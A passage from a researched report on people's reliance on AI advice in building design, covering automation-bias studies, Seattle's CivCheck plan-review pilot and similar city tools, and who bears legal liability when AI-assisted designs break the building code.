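The closest controlled experiment is about jet engine brackets, and its participants made the opposite mistake. In *Adopting "blackbox" engineering advice*, Nandy, Herrera and Goucher-Lambert (2025) recruited 90 people who had studied structural or solid mechanics, most of them students and only five of them working professionals. Participants saw pairs of brackets, with each one's weight and deformation under load, and chose the better design. A simulated AI recommended one bracket from each pair. When one bracket was better, the AI was right 71% of the time.

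In the first of two experiments, participants were better at ignoring bad AI advice than at using good advice. They typically chose correctly 83% of the time when the AI was wrong, but only 73% when it was right. In the second experiment, which added manufacturing time as a third consideration, there was no clear difference.

Participants often turned down a recommended bracket that was lighter but deformed more, and some of these rejections may have been good engineering. The scoring gave weight and deformation equal importance, but an engineer might reasonably care more about deformation in a part that holds up an engine. Participants could also see the relevant numbers, which a homeowner asking about a basement window cannot.

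When two brackets were about equally good, the AI's suggestion was arbitrary, yet participants in the first experiment followed it 78% of the time. In the second experiment, they followed it about as often as expected by chance. The first result suggests that people who resist an AI when they can see it is wrong may still follow it when the options seem about equally good.

A general habit of distrusting AI can also lead to code violations, because users may reject correct advice. Suppose a chatbot correctly tells an Arizona contractor that Scottsdale requires sprinklers in a new house. The contractor knows about the state ban on such rules, assumes the chatbot made up the requirement, and leaves the sprinklers out.

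Most of the AI advice that people reject may be correct. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where the AI was right 75% of the time, participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. They rejected a larger share of the wrong advice (about 39%, compared with 28% of the correct advice), but correct advice was three times as common.

### How trust survives

Good results seem to maintain trust in an AI more than they build it. Chong's *Human designers' dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate*, a study of truss design, found that designers' confidence in an AI changed when it performed badly but not when it performed well. Nandy and colleagues cite earlier work in which engineering designers began with high confidence in an AI, which they lost quickly when the AI was right only 20% of the time but kept when it was right 80% of the time.

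In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave 577 people an AI that made errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of the diagrams they asked for. People who saw more errors used it less. Errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones, although most people would presumably worry more about a colleague who failed at something simple.

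An answer based on an outdated code edition looks exactly like a correct one, whereas the flaws in a badly drawn diagram are visible on the screen. The mistake may not be discovered for months, if ever. An engineer who doesn't check will therefore remember a long run of answers that seemed correct, including some that were wrong, and treat that record as a reason not to check the next one.

### How far the medical results carry over

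Engineers would rarely face the conditions in these studies, which suggests that they would catch more errors than the radiologists and physicians did. The doctors had limited time, and planted errors affected 30% of the later mammograms and half of the written cases. An engineer can spend a day on a question and look up the answer in a published code. Real consequences might also make people more careful than they are in a simulation.

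Other differences suggest the opposite. A tool that is wrong 5% of the time gives its users less reason to stay alert than one that is wrong half the time. The physicians also knew they were in a study.

Results from ordinary clinical work are more encouraging. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors who had an AI's assessment of the patient with notes by doctors who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which suggests that the doctors were not copying from the AI. But the notes could also look alike because the doctors and the AI agreed, and the study did not directly test whether doctors catch errors, since none had been planted.

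Engineering fields also differ in how easily they can test AI's work. Chip designers interviewed for *Controlling Context* (2025) did not see AI's inaccuracy as a reason to avoid it. Testing and verification take up more than half the effort of designing a chip and regularly catch errors. Most software engineers surveyed in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026) rejected releasing AI-written code without review. A house designer can't check drawings by running them, as a software engineer can with a program. In the CROSS case, the slab was already supporting a wall when someone noticed a problem.

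The effect probably runs in the same direction in building work, since it appears in several professions and persists despite both training and experience. But its size does not carry over, so the 14-point loss among physicians is not a valid estimate for engineers.

### Which remedies work

General warnings are the easiest remedy to provide, but there is little evidence that they work. The physicians' 20 hours of training served as an extended warning, yet wrong advice still worsened their performance. They might have done even worse without the training, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

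A specific instruction to look for errors may help more. Rape (2026), in *Evaluating Student Concept Mastery through Critical Analysis of AI-Generated Engineering Mechanics Solutions*, gave 24 engineering students AI-written solutions in their exams and told them to identify any errors. They averaged 21.2 out of 25 on these questions and 19.1 on ordinary problems. However, they scored 18 on a solution with a fundamental flaw in its reasoning, while students who solved the same problem themselves scored 21.3. Small slips may be easier to find than a mistaken approach, like the one behind the slab, though the evidence is only one question in a small pilot.

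Confidence displays have produced the best result among professionals. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested 72 physicians with AI training on six cases, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a traffic light and a numerical rating for each recommendation. The ratings came from three language models from different families. Physicians who saw the display scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

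Errors were easier to catch with the traffic light in this study than they would be in practice, because the researchers had planted them in ChatGPT's recommendations and the three rating models had no particular reason to share them. On a code question, several models may have learned from the same outdated text and could all rate a wrong answer green. Such agreement is persuasive. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help abandoned a correct answer 1.7% of the time overall, but more than 10% of the time when the AIs agreed on a wrong one.

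AI explanations have a mixed record. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) tested heatmaps, which highlight the part of an image behind an AI's prediction. Siemens factory workers looked for defects in electronic products, and 113 American radiologists looked for lesions in chest X-rays. Everyone saw the AI's score, and half also saw a heatmap.

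| Group | Correct predictions followed (%) | Wrong predictions overruled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, score only | 93.5 | 86.4 |
| Factory workers, with heatmap | 98.6 | 96.9 |
| Radiologists, score only | 72.4 | 57.7 |
| Radiologists, with heatmap | 82.1 | 50.8 |

The heatmaps improved overall accuracy in both groups, but they helped only the factory workers catch the AI's mistakes. The radiologists mainly became more willing to agree with the AI. One likely reason is that the factory workers could compare the highlighted spot with a picture of a faultless product, while the radiologists had no such reference for each patient's lungs.

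Links to code sections should also help users notice errors. If a chatbot gives a footing depth of 12 inches and links to a rule that requires 18, the user can see the mistake. Links won't help if the answer leaves out a rule, such as the minimum area of an escape window.

Two other experiments also give little evidence that explanations help. Nandy and colleagues showed some participants an example of a similar bracket that the AI would have recommended, and found no evidence that it affected their decisions. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, changing the interface raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 67.8% to 77.4%. The share of wrong advice they rejected fell from 43.8% to 35.4%, though the drop was not detectable. A company that measured only how much its staff trusted or used the tool would have called that interface a success. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in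 AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends measuring whether users recover from the AI's errors, and finds that different tasks may need different kinds of support.

Another approach is to make people answer before they see the AI's answer. *Show me the evidence* (2026) groups methods like this, known as cognitive forcing, with others that push users to consider the evidence for themselves. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, teams rarely abandoned correct answers, which is mildly encouraging because they had an initial answer of their own to defend. But there is no comparison with teams that saw the AI's answer first, so the teams' knowledge may explain the result instead.

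Before asking a chatbot a code question, an engineer could write down the adopted edition, the local amendments and the rule they expect. They could then see whether the chatbot's answer differed, and would have the right documents open to settle it. This helps a homeowner much less, because they have no expected answer to write down, and it fails if the engineer and the chatbot both answer from the same outdated edition.

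## Do plan reviewers and cities' AI checking tools catch the error?

Plan reviewers send back many of the applications they see, and some cities now offer AI tools that check for errors first. Seattle published a detailed test of one. The tool's results matched the city reviewers' on about 92% of its checks, but it also passed an average of 1.4 items per application that the reviewers wanted corrected. Seattle did not record whether any error came from a chatbot, so the test is only indirect evidence of how well a city would catch bad AI advice.

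### Applications already failed often

In England, a developer needs the Building Safety Regulator's approval before starting work on a higher-risk building, a stage called gateway 2. *Building Control Approval application data* shows that the regulator approved 31% of the applications decided between October 2023 and March 2025. The other 69% were invalid, withdrawn or rejected. Among applications for new buildings, 77% were invalid, withdrawn or rejected.

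Many of these applications failed for simple reasons. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that 44% of the 1,089 applications decided were invalid, which often means that basic information was missing. Another 13% were rejected and 11% were withdrawn. The regulator analyzed a selection of applications it had rejected at a later stage. Among those for new buildings, 73% lacked detail and 45% proposed work that would break the building regulations. In the Fire Protection Association's *Lack of understanding and backlogs delay Gateway 2 application approvals*, an official who helped oversee the regulator called the missing details "fairly fundamental stuff".

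ChatGPT was available throughout this period, so some of the failed applications may have relied on AI. But developers can also leave out a document without using AI.

The approval rate has since risen to 92%, or 370 of 403 decisions, according to the Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* for the 12 weeks to November 1, 2026. The improvement is smaller than it looks because by February 2026 the regulator had stopped counting invalid applications in its percentages. Between May 11 and August 1, 2026, it approved 82% of 340 applications, but another 300 were invalid or withdrawn, according to FIS, a trade body for interiors firms. If those count as failures, as they did in the first figures, the approval rate was about 44%. The same calculation for new buildings gives about 68%, up from 23%.

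Seattle's reviewers also send most designs back, even for small projects. According to the City of Seattle's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report*, the median application for "middle housing", which includes townhouses and single-family homes, took 3.7 correction cycles and 161 days to get through plan review. (A median of whole numbers can't be 3.7, so this is probably an average.) Before plan review, applications went through about 2.6 rounds of screening for missing documents.

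Smoke alarms were wrong in eight of what appear to be 18 reviews that Seattle sampled, and nine of 12 zoning reviews found a building covering too much of its lot. With this many failures, a few extra errors from AI would not stand out in the totals, and permit files rarely show whether an error came from AI.

The number of correction cycles wouldn't reveal AI errors either. A reviewer returning drawings for three other mistakes can add a fourth to the same letter without causing another round. AI might even reduce the number of rounds while making designs worse, if it helps applicants fill in every form but gives them the wrong footing depth. England's approval rate has also changed so much for other reasons, including new staff and procedures at the regulator, that a modest effect of AI wouldn't be visible.

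### Seattle's test of CivCheck

CivCheck is software that pre-screens permit applications, checking them for errors before city staff review them. Seattle tested it between March and October 2025 on small residential projects. CivCheck's employees loaded real applications into the software, and city staff compared the results with their own reviews. No applicant used it to prepare an application during the test.

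The completeness test covered 29 applications that had recently gone through the city's initial screening. CivCheck ran 34 checks for problems such as missing forms, unsigned documents and site plans without a scale. City staff had recorded 90 reasons for sending these applications back, and CivCheck was not set up to check for 35 of them. CivCheck found 48 of the other 55 (87%), or 53% of all 90.

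CivCheck also flagged four applications for lacking a land survey that staff had decided not to require. One site had steep slopes, which normally make a survey necessary, so CivCheck had applied the usual rule correctly. Staff waived the survey because all the work was inside an existing basement, and the city's geotechnical team, which the screener had consulted, agreed that the slopes didn't matter.

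For the compliance test, city reviewers first examined 57 applications in the normal way, then looked at CivCheck's results for the same designs. The tool had 67 checks, but not all produced a result for every project. It ran 1,262 checks in total, or about 22 per application.

| Result | Share of checks (%) | Approximate number | Average per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivCheck and the reviewer agreed | 91.7 | 1,157 | 20.3 |
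| CivCheck passed an item that the reviewer wanted corrected | 6.4 | 81 | 1.4 |
| CivCheck flagged an item that the reviewer approved | 1.9 | 24 | 0.4 |

CivCheck was too lenient in 6.4% of its checks, missing 81 violations. The city's report calls these misses "false positives" because it treats a pass as the positive result. Most people would expect a false positive to be a false alarm, as it is in a medical test, so a reader who skims the report could easily think CivCheck was too strict.

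### What the 92% leaves out

The 81 violations that CivCheck missed make up 6.4% of all the checks, including those of the many items that complied. The report does not give the number of items the reviewers wanted corrected, so the share of violations that CivCheck missed cannot be calculated from it.

An appendix to the report allows a rough estimate of the share of errors CivCheck missed. It lists about 120 errors, and its percentages imply 12 zoning reviews and 18 reviews of structure and other building rules, or about four errors per review. At that rate, the 57 applications would contain about 230 errors if each had one of these reviews and about 460 if each had both, so CivCheck would have missed between 18% and 35% of them. The estimate could be far off because the appendix may not represent all 57 applications, but it shows how a tool with a 6.4% error rate can still miss a large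 part of what it is supposed to find.

The rate of agreement with reviewers can also overstate how well a tool finds errors. If reviewers wanted corrections on 230 of the 1,262 items, a tool that passed every item would agree with them 82% of the time. The City of Seattle described CivCheck as 87% accurate on completeness and 92% accurate on compliance, but these figures don't establish that it is better at compliance, the harder task. The 87% is the share of known problems that it found, and the same measure for compliance could be lower.

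The report also gives a second figure based on reviewers' comments. Reviewers left feedback on 86 of the 1,262 checks, and the city counted the other 1,176 as agreement. But reviewers' final decisions differed from CivCheck's results on about 105 checks, so reviewers disagreed at least 19 times without leaving feedback. The 91.7% figure is better because it is based on those final decisions.

But even that figure was calculated as if the reviewers were always right. If a reviewer and CivCheck both overlooked an undersized window, that counted as agreement. Some of the 24 flags that reviewers overruled may have been real violations. CivCheck's staff also adjusted the checks during the test to match reviewers' interpretations. That is a sensible way to improve the tool, but it means the final score is not entirely independent of the reviewers.

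A better test would use drawings with known violations, some of them based on wrong chatbot answers, and record what the tool and the reviewers each found.

### How a fixed rule differs from a chatbot's answer

CivCheck uses AI to read the drawings and forms and turn them into structured data. It then checks the data against rules that people write in advance. These checks are deterministic, so the same data always gives the same result, and reviewers can see the logic behind each result.

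To check the bedroom window that opens 20 by 24 inches, the AI would find the bedroom on the floor plan, match its window to the right entry in the drawings, and read the width and height. A fixed rule would then multiply the two, compare the result with the minimum of 5.7 square feet, and fail the window. The minimum would stay the same throughout the check, even if the owner had already bought the window and argued for keeping it.

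A city can also set up the rules to match the code edition it has adopted. Seattle's checks used the city's 2021 residential code and its 2025 municipal code. Someone has to update the checks when the law changes, or the tool will keep applying the old rule.

CivCheck can still be wrong if the AI misreads the drawing. For example, it might mistake the size of the window frame for the size of the opening, and a correctly applied rule could then pass a window whose opening is too small. Several of Seattle's reviewers complained that the software did not recognize text in images.

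CivCheck also covers only the rules someone has programmed, while a chatbot will attempt a question about any part of the code. Of CivCheck's 67 compliance checks, 20 covered zoning and most of the rest covered fire protection, room sizes, stairs and exits. Only two were listed under structure, one on design criteria and one on foundation drainage. Neither would have caught an underreinforced slab like the one in the CROSS case.

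### Why Seattle recommended completeness checks only

Seattle chose as its next step a voluntary pilot in which applicants use the tool to check whether their paperwork is complete. The compliance checks had scored well, but the city left them out of the pilot, mainly because they covered too little of the code to save much time.

Applicants save the most time when they avoid an entire round of review, which happens only if the tool finds everything that a reviewer would send back. If it finds eight errors out of ten, the applicant still has to wait for a reviewer to find the other two. Seattle's codes contain thousands of requirements, some of which are hard to reduce to a fixed rule. On average, six teams review each design at the same time, so a faster zoning review doesn't shorten the wait if the drainage team takes another month.

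The city projected that the checks it tested would cut the median time for initial screening from 54.5 days to 29, and that automating every screening check would cut it to 8. Plan review would fall from 161 days to between 117 and 146. The city assumed that applicants would fix everything the tool flags, but some probably would not.

The other reason was that compliance checks need "careful expectation-setting". An applicant whose design passes 22 code checks might conclude that the house is safe, a conclusion they would be unlikely to draw from learning that all the forms are present.

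The recommendation makes sense, but it limits the tool's ability to catch bad AI advice. A completeness check can confirm that the foundation plan is included and has a scale, but it won't detect that a chatbot supplied the wrong footing depth.

### Toronto, Los Angeles and Florida

Toronto also uses CivCheck, and has gone further than Seattle recommended. According to a City of Toronto page from August 2026, its voluntary pre-check covers missing documents, some zoning rules and some of the Ontario Building Code. It is open to projects on residential buildings with up to two homes, including additions, decks and garages. Each result is "likely compliant," "needs attention" or "not compliant."

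The city states clearly that the tool may not find every issue, that a good result does not guarantee a permit, and that staff carry out a full review whether or not the applicant has used the tool. "Likely compliant" is also a better label than "pass" because it indicates some uncertainty.

When an item needs attention, a Toronto applicant can upload a corrected file, show where the information is, or explain why the requirement does not apply. The last option would have helped with Seattle's basement project. An applicant could also use it to dispute a correct warning, perhaps with an explanation written by a chatbot, and the result would then depend on how carefully staff read the explanation.

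Los Angeles County launched a different tool, eCheck, for people rebuilding after the January 2025 fires. LA County (2025) told residents that results might take up to ten business days and that they could include the report in their permit application. In an article on the website of Archistar, the company that makes eCheck, Gordon writes that people check every plan three times before it reaches the local government's own staff, which probably explains the wait. If so, the results reflect the work of Archistar's staff as well as the AI, and they don't show how well the AI would do alone.

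LA County's presentation *Rebuilding Together Using AI-Assisted Plan Check* (2026) lists smoke alarms, room sizes, stairways and attic ventilation among the things eCheck can check. It also lists what eCheck can't yet check: structural plans and calculations, energy documents, and mechanical, electrical and plumbing plans. A county planner and a county engineer took part in the presentation, which included a section on the need for human review.

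Archistar went further in its part of the same presentation, saying that a pre-check could reduce technical reviews from three or more to one, and that some cities allowed none, with eCheck giving full approval automatically. Unlike Toronto, a city that allowed fully automatic approval would have no reviewers to catch what the tool missed.

Several places in Florida have adopted similar tools. The Florida League of Cities' *City Spotlights* (2026) describes a system in Naples that marks code problems on the plans so applicants can correct them earlier. In Hernando County, software checks applications for single-family homes and subdivisions, then sends those that pass to staff for final approval. The League advises cities to start with pre-screening and not to let AI make final decisions.

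It also advises them to track review times, resubmissions and staff hours saved. These measures are reasonable, but a tool that wrongly passed violations could improve all three, because a reviewer who trusted it would send back fewer applications and spend less time on each. A city could check for missed violations by having a reviewer recheck a random sample of passed applications without seeing the tool's results.

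### Does a pass make people less careful?

Some Seattle staff worried that applicants would treat a completed checklist as a substitute for complying with the code, and that reviewers would look only at the listed items. They preferred to present such lists as checks on whether an application was complete. Applicants also wanted accurate checks, and one small business owner would start to question the tool's suggestions if it was less than 80% accurate. But that owner would notice false alarms and probably not missed violations, because a missed violation looks the same as a passed check.

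Seattle's results show why an applicant shouldn't rely on a pass. If the 81 missed violations had been spread randomly over the 57 applications, about three-quarters of the applications would have had at least one. The violations were probably more concentrated, but many applicants could still have received a reassuring result for an application that a reviewer would send back.

The effect on reviewers matters more, since they are supposed to catch what the tool misses. In Seattle's test, reviewers finished their own work before they saw CivCheck's results, so the results could not have influenced their first reading. In regular use the order may be reversed. Toronto and Los Angeles County ask applicants to submit the pre-check report with their application. Toronto says this is to confirm that the applicant completed the pre-check, but a reviewer could still read "likely compliant" before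 opening the drawings. Automation bias usually arises in this kind of setting, as in the study of radiologists who saw a suggestion with each mammogram.

If reviewers check less carefully because of the tool, the effect on building safety depends on which rules the tool covers. In a hypothetical case, a reviewer and a tool each catch 80 of every 100 violations of the rules the tool checks. If applicants fix everything the tool finds, 20 violations reach the reviewer. A careful reviewer would miss four of them. A reviewer who stopped checking those rules would miss all 20, the same number as without the tool.

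Rules the tool doesn't cover have no such protection. Suppose a clean report makes the reviewer less careful with the structural drawings, so that they catch 60 out of 100 violations instead of 80. The number missed then doubles from 20 to 40. These invented figures suggest that a clean report does the most damage on subjects the tool doesn't check. Cities could reduce the risk by listing those subjects at the top of every report.

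AI checking tools could also make plan reviews more thorough. A Seattle reviewer said that CivCheck helped identify common minor corrections and left more time for complicated code issues. If most reviewers used the time that way, they would catch more of the serious errors. Seattle surveyed its reviewers but did not measure whether their later reviews became more or less thorough.

Shorter deadlines may take up the time that AI tools save reviewers. The Florida League of Cities' *Buyers Guide AI Tools for Building Permitting* (2026) notes that a state law in force since July 1, 2026, tightened review deadlines and gave cities five business days to review certain small residential permits. The League suggests that AI tools can help departments meet these deadlines. They probably can, but a tight deadline and an AI report that flags no problems both give a reviewer reason to hurry.

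### What site inspection can and cannot catch

Some projects now skip plan review. The City of Los Angeles has a self-certification pilot for single-family homes of up to three stories that the January 2025 fires destroyed. StateScoop reports that qualifying homes need a certification that the plans meet the California Residential Code but don't need a plan check by the city. Inspectors still visit the building, but if the designer relied on a wrong chatbot answer, the inspector might be the first city employee who could notice the error.

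Inspectors can catch errors they can see or measure, such as a bedroom window that is too small or a stair that is too steep. They can also find systems that don't work. CIBSE Journal's *Gateway to failure* describes late inspections of new high-rise housing in England that found noncompliant sprinklers, poor smoke extraction, and firefighting lifts that operated incorrectly. The regulator refused to let anyone move in until the developers fixed the problems.

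That case also shows the drawback of finding problems late. The developers could secure doors, reprogram lifts and upgrade the smoke control system, though some of this took extensive work. Inspectors had also criticized the building for having a single stairwell and no evacuation lift, but the published list of repairs includes neither a second stair nor a new lift. A designer could have added either to the plans fairly easily.

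Inspectors are much less likely to notice an error in the calculations behind the drawings. If the approved plan specifies half the steel a slab needs, the bars an inspector counts before the concrete is poured will match the plan. England's growing inspection program probably has the same limit, since the regulator's acting chief executive, Charlie Pugsley, described its purpose as "ensuring adherence to approved designs during construction".

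Inspectors also have limited opportunities to check the work. They have to measure footings before concrete covers them and check pipes and wires before the walls are closed. A heating system may seem fine on a mild day in September, even if it can't keep the bedrooms at 68°F in winter.

England's final inspections of finished buildings may eventually show how well its design approvals work, but it is too early to tell. BCIS's *Latest building control approval application data* (2026) reports that, as of November 1, 2026, no new buildings that had passed gateway 2 had active applications for final approval. A 92% approval rate for designs doesn't measure how many errors the regulator's reviewers missed.

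## Who is liable when AI-assisted work breaks the code?

An engineer who seals a design that relies on a wrong AI answer will probably pay for most of the damage, usually through an insurer. The city that approved the drawings and the company behind the AI system will probably pay nothing. These predictions are based on older law, because no court in the United States or England appears to have decided a claim over a building defect that came from a chatbot's answer.

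Suppose an engineer in Vancouver, Washington, is designing a house with a low garage roof beside a two-story wall. The engineer asks a chatbot what snow load the roof must carry. The chatbot gives the correct basic figure for the city but leaves out the extra load from snow that drifts against the taller wall. The loads standard cited in the building code requires the design to include both. The engineer sizes the beams for the lower load and seals the drawings. The city's reviewer sees the correct basic figure and approves the drawings. In the third winter, the beams sag and crack. Nobody is hurt, but repairs cost $80,000.

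| Party | Basis of responsibility | Usual defense | Likely outcome in Washington State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | The building code | Relied on the engineer and the permit | Has to repair the roof, then can claim the cost |
| Engineer | Contract and negligence | Met the standard of care | Pays most or all of the cost |
| Contractor | Contract | Built what the drawings showed | Pays little or nothing |
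| City | Careless plan review | Owes no duty to individual owners | Pays nothing |
| AI provider | Contract, negligence or product liability | Terms of use, and the engineer should have checked | Probably pays nothing, but no court has ruled |

### The permit is no defense

Under the City of Vancouver's code, approval of "plans, specifications and computations" does not approve any violation in them, even if the owner feels that the city accepted the roof by issuing the permit. Many American places, including Phoenix, take a similar rule from the model code. The Massachusetts State Board of Building Regulations and Standards' *Code of Massachusetts Regulations* also lets the building official require corrections to the drawings after issuing the permit and stop people from using a building that violates the code. Fullerton, California, adopted a stricter version, *Responsibility of permittee*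 (2022), under which nobody gains a vested right in work that breaks the code, so an owner there can't claim a right to keep a bad roof because the city let someone build it.

Vancouver could therefore order the owner to strengthen the roof even though the city's own reviewer approved it. The owner would have to comply even if they had honestly relied on the engineer, though that reliance would help them recover the cost afterward. An owner who designed the garage alone with a chatbot would face the same order and have no engineer to recover the cost from.

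### The engineer

The owner could sue the engineer for breach of contract and for negligence. The failed beams alone are not enough to win a negligence claim, so the owner would normally need another engineer to testify that a reasonable member of the profession would have allowed for drifting snow. That should be easy, since the rule is in a standard that structural engineers use all the time.

Kassabian and Lim (2024), an engineer and a construction lawyer in the United States, wrote that the engineer of record's firm remains responsible for errors in the documents it seals, and that software cannot legally take on a design professional's duties. English law is similar, according to the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that published a statement on liability for AI harms in July 2026. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* summarizes the taskforce's view that a professional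 may be negligent for choosing an unsuitable model or failing to check its output effectively. The statement does not bind judges, but Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI* quotes the taskforce's claim that English judges have directly adopted its earlier statements.

The engineer's best defense would be evidence that they properly checked the chatbot's figure. If they had compared it with the city's published design criteria, and the city had printed the wrong number, many careful engineers would have made the same mistake. This defense is weak for drifting snow, because anyone who opened the standard would have found the missing rule. The engineer might do better to rely on a contract clause that caps damages.

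If the original owner had sold the house before the beams cracked, the buyer would have no contract with the engineer but might still have a claim in Washington. In *Affiliated FM v. LTK* (2010), the state's Supreme Court allowed the insurer of the Seattle monorail's operator to sue an engineering firm over a fire, even though the operator had no contract with the firm. The bigger obstacle may be that Washington generally bars construction claims that first arise more than six years after the work is substantially complete. If an AI error stays hidden through six mild winters, the engineer may owe nothing.

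### The contractor

The contractor built the roof as drawn. In *United States v. Spearin* (1918), a case about a sewer at a naval dry dock, the US Supreme Court held that a contractor who has to follow the owner's plans is not responsible for defects in them. Courts in Washington and most other states follow the same principle.

A contractor who notices a mistake can't simply build it, though. Many American projects use the American Institute of Architects' general conditions, form A201. Under the 2017 edition, the contractor does not have to check the drawings against the code but must report any violation it discovers. A contractor who asked a chatbot to check the drawings, read that the drift load seemed to be missing, and built the roof anyway would therefore be worse off than one who never asked.

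The contractor also loses the *Spearin* defense by changing the design. If a chatbot said a cheaper beam was equivalent and the contractor used it without asking the engineer, the contractor would be liable for that choice and might have no insurance for design errors.

### The city

In *Taylor v. Stevens County* (1988), buyers sued a Washington county over code violations in a house it had permitted and inspected. The state's Supreme Court held that local governments owe individuals no duty to ensure that buildings comply, and left that duty with permit applicants, builders and developers. In California, sections 818.4 and 818.6 of the Government Code bar claims against cities over many permit decisions and over negligent inspections of private property.

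The leading English case, *Murphy v Brentwood District Council* (1990), is very close to the garage roof example. The council had sent the calculations for a house's concrete foundation to consulting engineers, who missed errors in them. The council approved the design, the foundation later cracked, and the owner sold the house for £35,000 less than it would otherwise have been worth. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled that the owner could not recover this purely financial loss from the council. The judges did not decide whether the council would have been liable if someone had been injured. A council that relied on an AI checking tool instead of consultants might well get the same protection, but no English court appears to have ruled on this.

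Rules like these are reasonable because a city that had to pay for every violation its reviewers missed would in effect insure every building in town, and it might respond by reviewing less. But they also mean that a city loses nothing in court if its reviewers start trusting AI reports too much.

A city could lose this protection if its own chatbot gives wrong advice. Washington's courts recognize an exception when someone asks an official a specific question, gets a clear but wrong answer, and justifiably relies on it. They have not decided whether a chatbot on a city's website can give such an answer. Whittaker explains that under English law, an organization will generally be liable for negligent misrepresentation if it presents a chatbot as communicating on its behalf, but the taskforce's statement does not cover public authorities' use of AI.

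### The AI provider

An engineer who wanted to recover the $80,000 from the AI provider would first have to overcome the contract's limits on liability. Kassabian and Lim expected software companies to have "rock-solid clickthrough terms" that disclaim all liability for output. In its terms of use from December 2024, OpenAI told users not to rely on its output as a substitute for professional advice and limited damages to $100 or the amount the user had paid in the previous year, whichever was greater. An engineer who paid $20 a month could recover at most $240 under that limit.

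The owner did not accept those terms for the engineer's account and could sue the provider directly. The owner could claim that the chatbot was a defective product, which in most American states does not require proving carelessness. But courts have generally refused to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became severely ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court, applying California law, refused to hold the publisher liable. It said earlier cases about faulty aviation charts were different because pilots use charts as technical tools, like a compass.

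A reader can doubt a chatbot's answer about snow loads, just as they can doubt an encyclopedia, but an engineer may use it the way a pilot uses a chart, to get a number and act on it. The comparison with a chart is more convincing for software sold specifically to read building codes than for a general chatbot.

Warnings would also help the provider. In May 2025 a Georgia state court rejected a radio host's defamation claim over a false statement by ChatGPT, partly because OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT made mistakes. However, the reader in that case had not believed the statement, whereas the engineer in Vancouver believed the AI's advice. The Australian tribunal that ruled against Inland Fireworks also held the user responsible for checking, although OpenAI was not a party to that case.

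Whittaker writes that under English law, the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely in most circumstances to be liable for uses it could not foresee or that others did not test sufficiently. The developer of a narrowly targeted application is more exposed, and a building-code assistant would seem to be such an application. England's strict liability for defective products probably doesn't cover pure software, though the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms, plans to review this.

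A European Union directive due to apply to products sold from December 9, 2026, changes the rule there by treating software as a product, so an injured person would not have to prove carelessness. Its preamble excludes mere information, such as the content of an e-book, but courts have not yet decided whether that exclusion covers a chatbot's wrong answer.

### Does this let the toolmakers off?

One objection is that this puts the cost on the wrong party. If a chatbot omits drifting snow when advising 200 engineers, their insurers may pay 200 claims. The provider could correct the fault once for everyone, but it has no liability costs pushing it to do so. Engineers also can't fully test a model that its maker may change next month.

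Defenders of the present rule can reply that the engineer knew a taller wall stood beside the roof and could read the adopted standard. The provider may have known neither the shape of the house nor that anyone would build from its answer. If engineers could blame the software, some would check less, and owners might have to pursue a distant technology company instead of an insured local firm.

This is a good argument for making the engineer answer to the owner, but a much weaker one for letting the provider contribute nothing afterward. A legal system can make the engineer pay the owner in full and then let the engineer recover a share from the provider. The main obstacle is the terms of use. Whittaker notes that parties may divide the risk by contract as they see fit, but that negotiations may work differently in practice. A firm of five engineers can't realistically bargain with OpenAI.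 A large firm buying a specialized code checker might be able to bargain with the seller, and it also has a stronger moral claim because the seller invited engineers to rely on the product to check code compliance.

### Using AI, and failing to use it

The owner's expert could testify that no careful engineer would take a design load from a general chatbot, because published tests show high error rates and the standard itself was a more reliable source. By this argument, asking the chatbot was itself a breach of the standard of care.

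The engineer could answer that the profession has always used fallible aids, such as handbooks, analysis software and junior colleagues, and that the legal question is whether the engineer checked them. This seems the better view. Copying the load from an old handbook would have been just as careless. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI*, the federal court in Minnesota that excluded Jeff Hancock's statement objected that he had let AI-generated answers replace his own judgment, not that he had used AI in his research.

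The taskforce thinks a professional could be negligent under English law for not using AI. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* gives the taskforce's three examples, none of which involves a building: a radiologist who does without an affordable and extremely effective system for finding tumors, an auditor with far too many transactions to check by hand, and a solicitor who does not tell a client that AI could help search a large set of documents. The test is what "a reasonable professional of a comparable rank/specialism" would have done, as Legal Futures quotes it, so expert witnesses and professional guidance would largely settle whether an engineer was negligent for not using AI.

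An owner in Washington could cite *Helling v. Carey* (1974), an unusual precedent in which the state's Supreme Court found two ophthalmologists negligent for not giving a 32-year-old patient a simple glaucoma test, even though their profession did not routinely test people under 40. The owner might argue that it was likewise negligent to skip an inexpensive AI check that would have flagged the drifting snow. Kassabian and Lim, drawing an analogy with self-driving cars, suggest that refusing to use a technology could become hard to defend once it is demonstrably better than most people at a task that affects safety.

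The glaucoma test was reliable, though, and nobody has shown that AI checks of building designs are. CivCheck, for example, probably missed a sizable share of the violations in Seattle's test. An engineer who reads the adopted standard can also find the drift rule without AI. The argument for a duty to use AI is stronger for work that people do badly by hand, such as comparing dimensions across 400 sheets of drawings, which is closer to the auditor's problem. No court in either country appears to have found an engineer negligent for not using AI.

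### Insurance and standard contracts

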